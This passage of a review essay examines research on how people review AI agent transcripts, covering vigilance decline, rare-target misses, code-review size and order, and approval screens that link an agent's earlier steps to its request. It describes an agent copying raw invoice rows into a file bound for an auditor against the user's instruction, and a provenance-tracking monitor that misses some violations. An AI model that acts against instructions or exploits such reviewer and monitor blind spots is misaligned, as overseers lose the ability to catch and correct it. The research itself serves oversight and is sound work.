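The estimates may also be somewhat too high. Only two of the 29 literature reviews reported that two people had independently selected the studies, and only one formally assessed the quality of those studies. Journals are more likely to publish positive results, and when one meta-analysis corrected for this, the benefit of replacing written text with speech fell from 0.38 to 0.20.

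### Beginners and experts

The expertise reversal effect is the finding that help that benefits beginners can be useless or harmful to people who know more. Kalyuga and colleagues demonstrated it in 2000 by training participants. At first, participants learned more from a diagram with a spoken explanation than from the diagram alone. After further training, this advantage disappeared, and a second experiment confirmed that the explanation now hindered learning.

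Cognitive load theory treats this as a case of redundancy, because the explanation tells experienced people only what they already know. Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn’t Fit All*, an article for teachers about a meta-analysis of 60 studies of the effect, offers an additional explanation, which is that support may make beginners feel more competent but experts less autonomous. If motivation is part of the cause, worse results among experts don't necessarily mean that their working memory was overloaded.

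The evidence that expertise matters is mixed. Noetel and colleagues compared effects for learners with high and low prior knowledge across 30 pooled results and found no significant difference. Some of the meta-analyses they covered did find one. For example, removing irrelevant details had an effect of 0.52 for people new to the subject, compared with 0.33 overall. But the pooled comparison is between different studies, which may also differ in ways other than their learners' prior knowledge. An experiment that trains people and tests them again is more direct, but few such experiments have studied redundancy.

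Suppose two people review the shop run, and the agent has written a paragraph beside its edit explaining how the code adds up sales. A new employee may need the paragraph to follow the edit. The programmer who wrote the order file doesn't need it, and reading it takes attention away from the edit. The effect therefore suggests showing the two reviewers different traces, or at least letting the programmer close the explanation.

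Expertise is also specific to a subject. A reviewer may have programmed for twenty years and know nothing about how this shop handles refunds. They could do without an explanation of the loop but would benefit from an explanation of the order statuses. A single setting for "beginner" or "expert" would serve this person badly. Trypke and colleagues recommend that future studies let learners fade out individual sources, which would better suit people with mixed knowledge.

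The expertise reversal effect concerns explanations, so it gives no reason to hide the edit, the file or the test log from an expert. A programmer who closes the agent's paragraph still has all three. The programmer is also the person most likely to remember the third status on seeing the list.

### Longer texts and distracted readers

Lessons in this research are usually short, so experiments with longer material are especially relevant. *Exploring the redundancy effect in print‐based instruction containing representations* compared three versions of realistic science texts: text alone, text with diagrams, and text with diagrams and captions. The groups differed in how difficult they found the material, but they reported about the same mental effort and scored about the same on the test.

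This result counts against the simple prediction that repetition does more harm as a text gets longer. Readers of print may avoid the harm by skipping what they have already understood. Finding no difference doesn't prove that the repetition was harmless, since a small effect could have gone undetected, but it suggests that cutting repetition alone is unlikely to improve a long document much.

Distraction may reverse the effect. In *Studying the effect of redundancy in a virtual reality classroom*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 104 fifth-grade pupils to a lesson with or without redundant material, either in a laboratory or in a virtual classroom with programmed interruptions. Pupils learned more without the redundant material in the laboratory, but more with it in the virtual classroom.

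The researchers think the interruptions were the main cause. A pupil who misses something the first time has another chance if the lesson repeats it. The virtual classroom differed from the laboratory in other ways too, and each of the four groups had only about 26 pupils, so this explanation needs further tests. If it is right, people who review agent runs between other tasks might benefit from a reminder of the original request beside a late edit, even though the request is already at the top of the transcript. The same reminder could slightly annoy someone who reads the whole run without a break.

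### Two versions that differ slightly

Yue, Bjork and Bjork (2013), in *Reducing Verbal Redundancy in Multimedia Learning*, tested whether a small mismatch in wording between two versions of the same content would help people learn. They expected the mismatch to be a "desirable difficulty", which makes studying harder but improves later memory. Learners who notice the different wording might compare the meanings to check that they agree, and so process the content more deeply.

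University students watched an animated slide show of just over four minutes about the life cycle of a star, with a 501-word spoken commentary. They then wrote down what they remembered and answered four transfer questions, which required combining facts from different parts of the lesson. In the first experiment, 105 students heard the commentary with the animation alone, with the animation and on-screen text, or with a black screen. Recall was lower when the animation included text identical to the commentary than when it had no added text (25% against 33%), though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Transfer scores were almost the same (34% without the text and 36% with it). With shortened and slightly reworded text, students recalled 39% and answered 50% of the transfer questions.

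The second experiment, with 137 students, separated the effects of shorter text and different wording. For example, stars "are born out of" nebulae in the commentary and "are created from" them in the slightly reworded text. The text with very different wording also had different sentence structures. The scores below are adjusted for how much the students said they already knew.

| On-screen text | Recall | Transfer |
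|---|---|---|
| Identical to the commentary | 31% | 39% |
| Same length, slightly reworded | 40% | 49% |
| Same length, very different wording | 28% | 30% |
| Shortened and slightly reworded | 45% | 53% |
| Shortened, with the commentary cut to match | 37% | 31% |

Students in the last row had the least to take in but did worse on transfer than students who read the same short text while hearing the full commentary, so a shorter lesson alone doesn't explain the pattern. The last row's lesson took only 90 seconds, however, and the researchers had to speed up the animation, which may have lowered the scores. The evidence for slight rewording is also weaker than the table suggests, because its advantage over identical text was not quite significant for recall and well short of significance for transfer. The clearest result is that the shortened, reworded text led to better recall than the identical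 text.

The students' preferences didn't match these results. About half wanted text identical to the commentary, and only about a quarter wanted a summary. Designers who ask reviewers which trace they like best could therefore choose one that works less well.

The experiment by Yue and colleagues is the closest to checking of the redundancy experiments described here, because its proposed benefit depends on people comparing two accounts. Its result may be a reason not to word a self-report exactly like the log. But the two versions differed only in wording, so students who compared them had no factual disagreements to find, and the experiment did not test whether students noticed the changes in wording.

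### What the tests measured

The scoring in these experiments also didn't require the detail a reviewer needs. Yue and colleagues gave full credit for any answer that conveyed the main point, whatever its wording, so a student who wrote that stars first form from particles of dust and gas earned the point without mentioning nebulae. That is a sensible way to measure understanding of a lesson, but in the shop run, a reviewer who remembered only that the order file mentions refunds would have understood the main point and still missed the error.

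Trypke and colleagues list 63 studies, none of which measured how many planted errors learners found. This is partly because they looked for experiments on multimedia learning that were followed by a test. The nearest example is an experiment by Rop and colleagues, in which people learned words of an artificial language with matching or mismatched pictures. The mismatched pictures hurt learning at first, but the harm disappeared as people gained experience with the task. The literature review attributes this to learners ignoring the pictures. That solves the problem for learners but wouldn't work for a reviewer, who would miss an error by ignoring a mismatch.

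*A framework for learning from erroneous examples and meta-analysis of empirical research* (2025) pools 177 results from 42 papers on teaching with deliberate errors. The papers compared how much people learned from erroneous examples with how much they learned from correct examples or problem solving. The meta-analysis found that people learned more from erroneous examples when the lesson explained the errors or prompted learners to explain them. Both kinds of help require a teacher who already knows where the errors are.

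A small change to the star lesson would test how well students spot contradictions. The researchers could put a false statement in the commentary, leave the on-screen text correct, and ask students to report any contradiction. The shortened text contained 12 of the lesson's 14 main ideas. If the false statement concerned one of the two missing ideas, only students with the full text could check it. The shortened text produced the best learning, but students using it could then catch fewer errors. To measure false alarms as well, the researchers would need lessons in which the commentary and text differ in wording but agree on the facts.

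## Experiments on people who inspect long material for rare errors

Learners in the redundancy experiments could trust their lessons, but psychologists and software engineers have also run experiments in which people look for targets such as a faint signal, a weapon in a suitcase or a bug in a program. The experimenters know where the targets are, so they can calculate what share people find. They have measured how that share changes with time, the rarity of targets and the amount of material.

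### Detection over a long watch

In 1943, the British air force commissioned the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study why its radar operators were missing German submarines, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, a review of research on sustained attention. Mackworth built a simplified version of the job in which people watched a clock hand that moved in regular steps and reported the occasional double step. *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance* notes that the sessions lasted more than two hours, and that even highly motivated people struggled to complete them without mistakes.

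Mackworth published the first results in 1948. In *The vigilance decrement*, Klein and Feltmate (2025) report that people had become clearly worse at detecting both sights and sounds after the first half hour, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. In a later experiment, 30-second interruptions every five minutes greatly reduced it.

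A catch rate can fall for more than one reason. People may become worse at telling a double step from a single one, which psychologists call a loss of sensitivity. They may also start to demand stronger evidence before they report anything, which is called a stricter criterion. *Beyond detection rate* warns that researchers who record only detections can't tell these two causes apart. Recording false alarms helps, because a stricter criterion lowers false alarms as well as catches.

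Most early experiments suggested that people caught fewer targets over time because they adopted a stricter criterion for reporting one. In 1969, Baddeley and Colquhoun showed people a row of six discs every two seconds and asked them to report any row in which one disc was larger. Catches and false alarms both tended to fall with time, while sensitivity stayed the same. In the late 1970s, Parasuraman found a loss of sensitivity only when sounds came quickly, at 30 a minute, and listeners had to compare each one with a loudness they remembered. That combination probably demands the most working memory.

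A 1995 meta-analysis found some loss of sensitivity in the vast majority of 138 experimental conditions. Thomson and colleagues objected that people in many modern vigilance tasks make almost no false alarms. When people adopt a stricter criterion, their false alarms can't fall much further, so the change looks like a loss of sensitivity. In their experiment, people had to report words for four-legged creatures. For one group, the researchers mixed in words for creatures without four legs, which tempted people into false alarms. When they analysed only the responses to these words and the targets, the loss of sensitivity disappeared and the stricter criterion remained. A reanalysis of another large data set attributed the apparent loss of sensitivity to lapses, in which people failed to respond at all.

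Psychologists also disagree about why this happens. *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* describes overload theories, in which monitoring is stressful and demanding and uses up mental resources. In underload theories, the task is so monotonous that people's minds wander. Another proposal is that people expect too many targets at first and report fewer as they learn the true rate, which would make the stricter criterion a reasonable adjustment. Klein and Feltmate think each theory is partly true but none will explain all the results.

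The dispute matters for design because a simpler trace should help reviewers stay attentive for longer if they are overloaded, but if they are bored, it might do nothing or even leave them with less to engage their attention.

The half-hour figure applies best to someone who watches an agent live, because a signal on the clock is visible only briefly. Klein and Feltmate quote the psychologist Donald Broadbent's 1971 conclusion that detection does not decline when signals stay in view. The steps of a finished run stay in view, so a reviewer's detection may not decline in the same way, although the reviewer can still get tired or bored.

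### When targets are rare

Airport screeners and radiologists have a task closer to reviewing a finished run. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the image stays on the screen until they choose to move on. Their targets are also rare, with only three or four cancers per 1,000 women screened in North America.

In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner used an artificial baggage-screening task to test whether people miss more targets when targets are rare. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, which gives these figures, lists later experiments that found the same effect with letters, driving hazards, mammograms and pictures of skin lesions. Trained radiologists and airport security officers show the effect too.

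The usual explanation is that people stop searching too soon. If nearly every bag is safe, a searcher learns to say "nothing here" after a quick look. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* reports that many misses occur because the searcher never looked directly at the target. Eye-tracking studies of radiologists attribute more than a third of missed cancers to this kind of incomplete search. Another explanation, which *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* applies to some experiments, is that people get so used to pressing the "absent" key that they press it before they finish looking. This habit would matter less in a 20-minute review than in a search lasting a few seconds.

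The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including having two people search together and forcing people to respond more slowly. The only one that worked was inserting short bursts of trials in which targets were common and people received feedback. People then caught a larger share of the rare targets between bursts. They also raised more false alarms, so they had probably become more willing to report a target, and not necessarily better at recognising one.

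Rewards also help to some extent. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets more quickly and accurately when targets had unequal rewards, but a target's frequency still influenced them more than its reward did.

### One transcript length, two error rates

A reviewer of agent runs could face the same problem as agents improve. Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 runs, each with a 200-step transcript, and each faulty run contains one error. In the first case, half of the runs are faulty, and the reviewer catches 90% of the faulty runs and wrongly rejects 10% of the correct ones. In the second case, only one run in a hundred is faulty, but the reviewer catches and wrongly rejects runs at the same rates. In the third case, one run in a hundred is again faulty, but the reviewer has adapted to the lower rate and catches 70% of the faulty runs and wrongly rejects 2%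 of the correct ones. These rates are all invented.

| | 1 in 2 faulty | 1 in 100 faulty, same habits | 1 in 100 faulty, adapted habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty runs | 500 | 10 | 10 |
| Caught | 450 | 9 | 7 |
| Missed | 50 | 1 | 3 |
| False alarms | 50 | 99 | about 20 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 90% | 8% | 26% |

The share of alarms that are right falls from 90% to 8% even though the reviewer's skill and habits haven't changed, so someone has to investigate 108 alarms to find nine errors. The reviewer will probably begin to doubt their own suspicions, and an author whose correct work they keep rejecting will complain.

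Adapting cuts the number of wrong verdicts from 100 to 23, so it is reasonable if a miss is no more harmful than a false alarm. But if a missed error could delete a customer's data, the two extra misses may well do more harm than the 79 false alarms that adapting prevents.

The reviewer could adapt by reading fewer steps or by demanding stronger evidence before rejecting a run. If errors are equally likely at every step, reading only the first 156 steps would lower the catch rate from 90% to about 70%, but it would lower the false alarm rate only from 10% to about 8%, because the reviewer would be just as suspicious of the steps they read. Demanding stronger evidence would also lower both rates. A real reviewer would probably do some of each.

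The transcripts have 200 steps in all three cases, so length doesn't explain the difference in the catch rate. A length limit that worked when half the runs were faulty could fail once faults became rare. The reviewer catches a smaller share of the better agent's errors but still misses fewer of them, three instead of 50.

### Size and order in code review

Code review, in which programmers check one another's changes before adding them to a project, is the closest established task to reviewing an agent's transcript, because errors can involve several distant places in the material. In *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli asked 50 developers to review one small and two large changes to an unfamiliar text editor. Reviewers saw 31 lines with three defects in the small change, and 233 lines with ten defects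 and 490 lines with nine in the large ones. On average, they found 59% of the defects in the small change and 35% in the large ones.

Some defects are harder to find than others, so the researchers also compared defects of a single type, in which the programmer had passed two values to a function in the wrong order. In the small change, 38 of 50 reviewers found the defect (76%). Among those who reviewed the 490-line change before the other large one, 9 of 25 found one (36%). A reviewer can find such a defect only by comparing the line that uses the function with the line that defines it. Baum and colleagues call defects that depend on several parts of the code "delocalized", and the error in the shop run is another example.

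Forty-five of the developers also took a working memory test, in which they remembered letters while doing arithmetic. Those with higher scores tended to find more delocalized defects, though the correlation was modest (0.24, where 1 means the two rankings match perfectly). For all other defects it was almost zero. This fits the idea of element interactivity well, because working memory mattered only when a reviewer had to relate several parts. But time spent reviewing was a stronger predictor than memory score.

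The experiment doesn't establish that large changes overload reviewers. If they did, the increase in size should have affected people with lower memory scores more, and Baum and colleagues found no reliable sign of this. They conclude that reviewers may have put in less effort than the large changes needed. The average times are consistent with that. Reviewers spent about 16 seconds per displayed line on the small change, 7 on the 233-line change and 3 on the 490-line change. Part of this difference must be because the small change always came first, when reviewers were still getting used to the code and the tool.

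The number of lines also did not predict the catch rate for the two large changes. Reviewers found 35% of the defects in each, although one showed more than twice as many lines as the other. The shorter change had more complicated logic, which may have offset the benefit of having fewer lines.

The researchers also varied the order of the parts in each large change, sometimes keeping related parts together and sometimes scattering them. The median reviewer found 10.1 defects an hour with the better orders and 7.0 with the worse ones, but individual results varied so much that the difference could be due to chance.

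There is better evidence that it matters whether a file comes first or last. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) gave 106 participants a code change spanning five short files, with one defect in the first file and an unrelated one in the last. They swapped those two files for about half of the participants.

| Defect | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
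|---|---|---|
| A condition that overlooked one case | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| A missing "break" command | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

Only the first difference was statistically significant. Fregnan and colleagues report it as 64% lower odds of finding the defect, where the odds are the number of people who found it divided by the number who didn't. *Breaking the Alphabet* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026), a survey of 1,355 developers, repeats this as "64% less likely", which is an exaggeration because the share of people who found the defect fell from 61% to 36%, or by about two fifths.

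The first file was on the screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1, so participants probably examined the last file less thoroughly. Position made a difference even though the whole change had only about 250 lines. When asked about the defect with the overlooked case, 73% of participants said that the position of its file had not affected whether they found it.

Records of real projects show a similar pattern for comments, but a much weaker one for bugs. Fregnan and colleagues examined 219,476 pull requests, which are sets of proposed changes to a project, and found that later files received fewer comments. In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) analysed 330,343 pull requests to see whether later files also needed more bug fixes. Among files that were changed again, the next change was a bug fix for 56.7% of files in first position and 61.5% of files in thirtieth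 position.

With each additional file in a pull request, the odds that any one file would receive a comment also fell by about 8.7%. Bug fixes were most common after pull requests of two or three files and after those of more than 20, and least common after those of around ten. Rahman and colleagues suggest that very small changes give reviewers too little context. They can't confirm this from their data, because they identified bug fixes by words such as "fix" and "error" in programmers' notes, and a later fix doesn't prove that the reviewer could have seen the bug. But the pattern is a reason to doubt that a smaller change is always safer.

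### The limit of 200 to 400 lines

Many programmers have heard that nobody should review more than 200 to 400 lines of code at once. Duerschmid's *Modern Code Review* presents this as one of several "rigid numerical limits to human code comprehension". The number comes from a study at Cisco by Smart Bear, which sold Cisco its code review software.

Smart Bear summarised the study in an article on CM Crossroads. Over ten months ending in 2006, 50 developers carried out 2,500 reviews covering 3.2 million lines of code. In reviews of more than 200 lines, they found far fewer defects per 1,000 lines. The company concluded that 200 lines was a good limit and 400 "the absolute maximum".

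Nobody knew how many defects the code contained, so the study couldn't measure what share of them reviewers caught. If a 200-line change and a 1,000-line change each contain ten defects and reviewers find them all, the number found per 1,000 lines still falls from 50 to 10. Large changes may well have fewer defects per line, for example when a programmer moves a block of old code to a new file.

The threshold looks even less meaningful because reviewers in the full study found defects at a roughly constant rate per hour whatever the size of the change, as Conley notes in *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*, a blog post about the relevant chapter. The study gives about 15 an hour as typical. At that rate, a reviewer working for one hour will find 75 defects per 1,000 lines in a 200-line change, 37.5 in a 400-line change and 15 in a 1,000-line change. The figure falls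 smoothly, with no break at 200 or 400 lines, because the same 15 defects are divided by more lines.

Smart Bear also recommended stopping after 60 minutes. It based this limit on a maximum of 400 lines and a maximum speed of 400 lines an hour, and also referred to other studies without naming them. The defect counts came from a sample of 300 reviews, 61% of which found no defects.

Later versions of the rule are stronger than the original. SmartBear now advertises a guide by saying that defect density is "almost zero after 400" lines. But Baum and colleagues' reviewers found 35% of the known defects in a 490-line change. Duerschmid also cites a more recent study in which 66% to 75% of all detected defects were in pull requests of 200 to 400 lines. However, that share depends on how much of the code was in pull requests of that size. If 70% of it was, reviewers who were equally good at every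 size would produce the same result.

Keeping reviews small may still be sensible, since Baum and colleagues found a higher catch rate in a much smaller change, but their experiment does not support a limit of 400 specifically.

The Cisco study also bears on agents' explanations of their own work. In about 15% of the reviews, the author had added notes to guide the reviewer, and these reviews turned up almost no defects. Smart Bear thought that authors might have found their own mistakes while writing the notes, or that the notes might have led reviewers to check only what the author described. The company read 300 of these reviews, saw reviewers arguing with the notes and raising other issues, and decided on the first explanation. Conley finds the second more believable and asks how often reviewers found defects in the lines that had notes, which the study doesn't report.

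### From lines and minutes to steps

People can lapse, expect few errors, stop early or hurry through the last file even if nothing on the screen is repeated, so most of these explanations aren't evidence for the redundancy effect. The correlation between working memory and finding delocalized defects is closer to cognitive load theory, but it doesn't support that effect either, because it concerns how many parts a reviewer must relate.

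Cutting repetition could still help for one of these other reasons. Suppose a reviewer always gives up after 156 steps, and 44 of the 200 steps in a transcript are exact repeats. Removing the repeats would let the reviewer reach the end and catch more of the errors late in the run, including simple ones that involve a single entry. If the redundancy effect were the cause, the largest gain should instead be for errors that involve several entries, wherever they occur. A designer who saw only a higher overall catch rate couldn't tell which had happened.

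A limit in lines is hard to apply to a transcript because steps differ so much in size. The shop run has only seven steps, but the two files and the test log come to 244 lines, more than Smart Bear's preferred limit. Most of the lines in the shop run are material the agent read, whereas most lines shown in a code review are there because the author changed them or something next to them. If the agent opened the order file again, the transcript would gain 140 lines but no new decisions to check.

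The steps in an agent transcript also depend on one another, while the targets in these experiments mostly don't. One double step of Mackworth's clock hand is unrelated to the next, and Fregnan and colleagues deliberately kept their two defective files unconnected. If an agent misreads a file at step 20 and relies on its mistake for the next 100 steps, the reviewer has many chances to notice that something is wrong. But those steps are consistent with one another, which may make the mistake more convincing. We can't tell from these experiments which effect is stronger.

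A team could try to find a length limit for its own transcripts by planting errors and measuring what share of them reviewers catch at different lengths. At a realistic rate of one faulty run in a hundred, reviewers would have to check 10,000 runs to encounter 100 errors. Planting errors more often would be much quicker, but reviewers would come to expect them, and the team would probably overestimate how many errors they catch in ordinary work.

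## Experiments that rearrange the evidence without removing any

An interface can keep the whole record and put related entries side by side. Cognitive load theorists recommend this remedy for split attention, the difficulty of combining separate sources that are each necessary. In the simple model of folding, such an interface leaves s at 1 because it hides nothing, so the catch rate can improve only through d, the chance that the reviewer notices evidence on the screen. Several groups have recently tested such displays on people who check the work of AI systems.

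### Four screens for approving the same request

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, studied the moment when an agent stops to ask a person to approve an action. In their main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor only the summary totals. The agent later copies raw invoice rows into report.csv and asks to send that file to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary. The request breaks the user's instruction only because the agent put raw rows in the file several steps earlier. To notice this, a person has to combine the instruction, the earlier step and the request, much as in the shop run.

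The researchers compared four screens:

- The bare prompt gives a short description of the action.
- The second screen adds the exact arguments, meaning the tool, file and recipient that the agent would use.
- The third adds the user's original instruction and a log of everything the agent has done, in order of time.
- The linked screen contains the same facts as the log. It puts the instruction at the top, highlights the earlier events that matter, and states their combined effect just above the buttons. In the invoice example it reads "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows", and adds that the agent would now send that file to the auditor. It doesn't say whether this breaks the instruction, so the person still has to decide.

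Twenty of the 80 volunteers used each screen. Each volunteer decided on 12 requests, six of which broke the user's instruction, for a total of 960 decisions. In the table, a higher workload score means volunteers found the task more demanding.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved (of 120) | Legitimate requests approved (of 120) | Comprehension | Median time | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare prompt | 66 (55.0%) | 110 (91.7%) | 57.1% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
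| Exact arguments | 52 (43.3%) | 108 (90.0%) | 67.9% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| Chronological log | 39 (32.5%) | 105 (87.5%) | 76.7% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| Linked | 29 (24.2%) | 103 (85.8%) | 81.7% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Volunteers who saw the log approved 27 fewer unsafe requests than those who saw only the prompt, and linking the same facts reduced unsafe approvals by another 10. Only the comparison between the log and the linked screen tests split attention, because the earlier screens lacked some of the evidence.

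Ten fewer approvals among 120 is half a request per person (1.45 of the six unsafe requests, against 1.95), so a few unusually careful or careless volunteers could have produced the difference. Hossain and colleagues adjusted for the type of task, the length of the workflow, the order of the requests, and variation between people and scenarios, and estimated the difference at −7.9 percentage points. The 95% credible interval runs from −19.7 to 3.8, which means that, under their statistical model, the true difference has a 95% chance of lying in that range. The estimate favours the linked screen, but the data are also compatible with no effect or slight harm.

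People also turned down more legitimate requests when the screens were fuller, rejecting 10 with the bare prompt, 15 with the log and 17 with the linked screen. These false alarms grew much less than the number of catches, so the fuller screens probably did more than make people suspicious. But half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe. If only one in a hundred were unsafe and people behaved the same way, then in every 1,000 requests, people using the linked screen would stop 7.6 of the 10 unsafe ones and hold up 140 legitimate ones. With the log, they would stop 6.8 and hold up 124.

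Besides printing two sources next to each other, the linked screen picks out the relevant events and joins them in a sentence, so the person has less to search for and less to work out. A fifth screen that only highlighted those events in the log would have shown how much the sentence contributed.

### Low workload and unsafe approvals

Volunteers found the bare prompt the least demanding of the four screens, but they approved more unsafe requests with it than with any other. They had little to read and no instruction to compare the request with. A designer who chose the screen with the lowest workload score would have picked the one with the lowest catch rate, 45%.

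Cognitive load theorists wouldn't recommend the bare prompt either, because most of the load it avoids is intrinsic, meaning it comes from the task itself, which is comparing the request with the instruction. But the questionnaire gives a single total, so a designer can't tell whether a lower score reflects a clearer screen or less checking.

The log and the linked screen require the same check, so their scores are easier to compare. If linking removed much extraneous load, the score should have fallen noticeably, but it was 43.0 with the linked screen and 44.3 with the log. People decided about five seconds faster with the linked screen, although the interval for that difference runs from almost zero to 11.0 seconds. They may have used the effort they saved to check more carefully, but the scores can't confirm this.

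Workload fell much further in *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025), in which 18 people examined the reasoning that a language model had written before it answered a question. Each person saw one piece of reasoning as plain text, another as nested blocks and a third as a timeline. For the two visual layouts, a second model had sorted the reasoning into phases, such as the first solution and the checks that followed, and summarized each one. These layouts kept all the original text, but they added summaries and hid the text until someone clicked to open it, so they differed from plain text in more than arrangement.

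Median workload was 20.5 out of 100 for plain text, 15.0 for the timeline and 12.5 for the blocks, though only the difference between the blocks and plain text was statistically significant. People also wrote better summaries of the model's strategy with either visual layout (a median of 1.5 out of 2, against 1.0). They estimated far more accurately how much of the reasoning was checking, but they could read that share directly off the visual layouts. When asked to find the step where the model became confident of its answer, 13 of 18 succeeded with the blocks, 11 with plain text and 8 with the timeline.

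None of this helped people judge whether the model's answer was correct. Seventeen of 18 judged correctly with plain text, 17 with the blocks and 16 with the timeline. The questions were easy, for instance a two-step sum about selling hair clips, and Felder and colleagues don't report planting any errors. Because nearly everyone was right with plain text, the experiment couldn't have detected an improvement. It shows that people can find a layout much less tiring and understand the reasoning somewhat better, but not whether they would catch more mistakes.

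Readers evidently don't need a visual layout to notice that a model repeats itself. In one of the experiment's three pieces of reasoning, 88% of the steps were checks and refinements. Fifteen people reported unnecessary steps when they read plain text, and 14 did so with each of the visual layouts.

### Errors in short mathematics solutions

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave 125 students solutions to school mathematics problems, some with planted errors. Each solution was four to seven steps long, and the students were asked whether it was correct and, if not, which step was wrong. One problem asks for the area in square feet of a bathroom floor that is 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 long. The floor measures 60 by 120 inches, or 5 by 10 feet, so its area is 50 square feet. A faulty solution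 might leave out the conversion from inches to feet.

The researchers randomly assigned each student to one of four formats. One was plain text. Another showed the same text one step at a time, with coloured numbers and a summary of the problem beside it. The third presented the steps as lines of simple code. The fourth was a graph with lines connecting each quantity to the results calculated from it. For the bathroom, a line would run from "60 inches" to "5 feet", and another from "5 feet" to the area.

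| Format | Correct verdicts | Faulty step located | Mean time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 s |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 s |
| Code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 s |
| Linked graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 s |

Nine of every ten solutions were wrong. A student who rejected all of them without reading would have scored 90%, better than the average in any group. The scores for correct verdicts are therefore weak evidence, because a format that only made students more suspicious would also have raised them. The experiment also provides very little evidence about false alarms, since each student saw only one correct solution.

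The results for locating the faulty step are more convincing. Someone who rejects a solution blindly has to guess among four to seven steps and will be right at most a quarter of the time. Students with the graph located 19 percentage points more of the faulty steps than students with plain text, so they probably did find more errors. The statistics need some caution because Zhou and colleagues print exactly the same overall test result for verdicts, located steps and time, which looks like a copying mistake. Their separate comparisons of each format with plain text do differ from one another, and they found no significant difference in time.

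The graph itself may explain only part of the improvement. All three interactive formats kept the problem in a panel beside the solution, summarised its key numbers and gave each quantity its own colour. The interactive text had these features but no graph, and it raised accuracy by 7 points for verdicts and 13 for locating the step, compared with 12 and 19 for the graph. The difference between the two formats was not statistically significant. The colours and the side panel could well have reduced split attention, since students could match a number in a step to its source without searching. Showing one step at a time could also have helped by making students look at every step.

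The summary of the problem repeated numbers from the problem statement directly above it, so according to the redundancy effect it should have done some harm. Students did better with formats that included the summary than with the plainest format, though the experiment can't isolate the summary's influence.

### Errors that span several steps

If these displays work by reducing split attention, they should help most when a reviewer has to combine evidence from several places to find an error, since an error visible in one line requires no combining.

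The approval experiment gives this prediction little support. When volunteers could see the problem only by combining the request with earlier steps, they approved 29 of 80 unsafe requests with the log and 22 of 80 with the linked screen, a drop of about 9 percentage points. When the request was unsafe by itself, for example because the recipient was forbidden, approvals fell by almost as much, from 10 of 40 to 7 of 40. For violations that depended on several steps, where the theory would predict the largest gain, volunteers approved 7 of 30 with either screen.

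Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain a chain that runs through several files. That is plausible, but volunteers who used the log approved 23% of the requests involving such chains, compared with 32.5% of unsafe requests in general, so the chains may not have been especially hard to follow. With 30 decisions per screen, one or two people could change this result.

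Zhou and colleagues could have tested the same prediction, since their nine types of error included miscalculations, which a student can see in one line, and wrong values from the problem, which a student can detect only by comparing the line with the problem. The formats didn't differ significantly for any single type. But each student saw only one example of each type, so each format had only about 31 judgements of each type, too few to detect any but a very large difference.

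In *From Review to Reuse*, a graph of the agent's steps helped reviewers very unevenly. Twenty people judged finished runs in an ordinary chat interface, with or without the graph. They were right in 7 of 23 sessions without it and in 15 of 23 with it. The graph also let them open each step and see its inputs and outputs, so they had more evidence as well as a better arrangement. Every run contained an error, so the study didn't measure false alarms.

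The graph helped most in a run where the agent sent two groups of news articles to each other's destinations. Five of six people noticed the error with the graph and one of six without it, because the lines led to the wrong places. The graph helped least in a run where the agent mistook a fictional town on a job applicant's CV for a European one. Three of six people noticed with the graph and two of six without it, since a graph of the agent's steps doesn't show whether a town exists.

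The spreadsheet task, in which the agent failed to filter out old reviews, was the most like the shop run. Nobody caught the error without the graph, and two of six people caught it with the graph. The only clue in the graph was a missing line between the step that read the old reviews and the step that wrote the new ones, which is hard to notice unless the reader already expects a line there.

Results also varied with how people used the graph. Those who looked at both the graph and the output but didn't compare them judged correctly in 4 of 8 sessions, while those who checked one source against another did so in 11 of 13. More careful people may be more likely to compare, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the graph. Still, the pattern fits the idea that reviewers find errors by comparing records, and a display that puts the right records side by side makes that easier.

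### Software that finds the connection

A person or a program has to identify which records are connected. Hossain and colleagues wrote the scenarios for the approval study, so the linked screen always showed a correct connection. They also built a monitor to find connections automatically. It records what the agent does, without relying on the agent's own account, and tracks which files the agent made from which others. In a separate test without participants, the monitor detected 107 of 120 violations. It found 38 of the 40 visible in the request itself and 69 of the 80 that depended on earlier steps. Without the record of which files came from which, it found only 48 of those 80.

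In everyday use, the linked screen would therefore sometimes leave out the connection that matters. A person who relies on the statement above the buttons might then check the log less carefully than someone who never had one. Hossain and colleagues recognise this risk and call for an experiment with wrong and incomplete statements. That experiment has not been run, so their 24.2% applies only to people using a screen that is always right.

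The monitor's method suits the invoice example because the agent copied data from one place to another. In the shop run, the agent copied nothing from the order file into its edit. The two are related by meaning, because the edit handles one kind of refund and the file lists two. A cautious monitor could record that the agent read the order file before making the edit, but that would link the edit to all 140 lines when the reviewer needs only one.

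### From 12 steps to an 84-minute run

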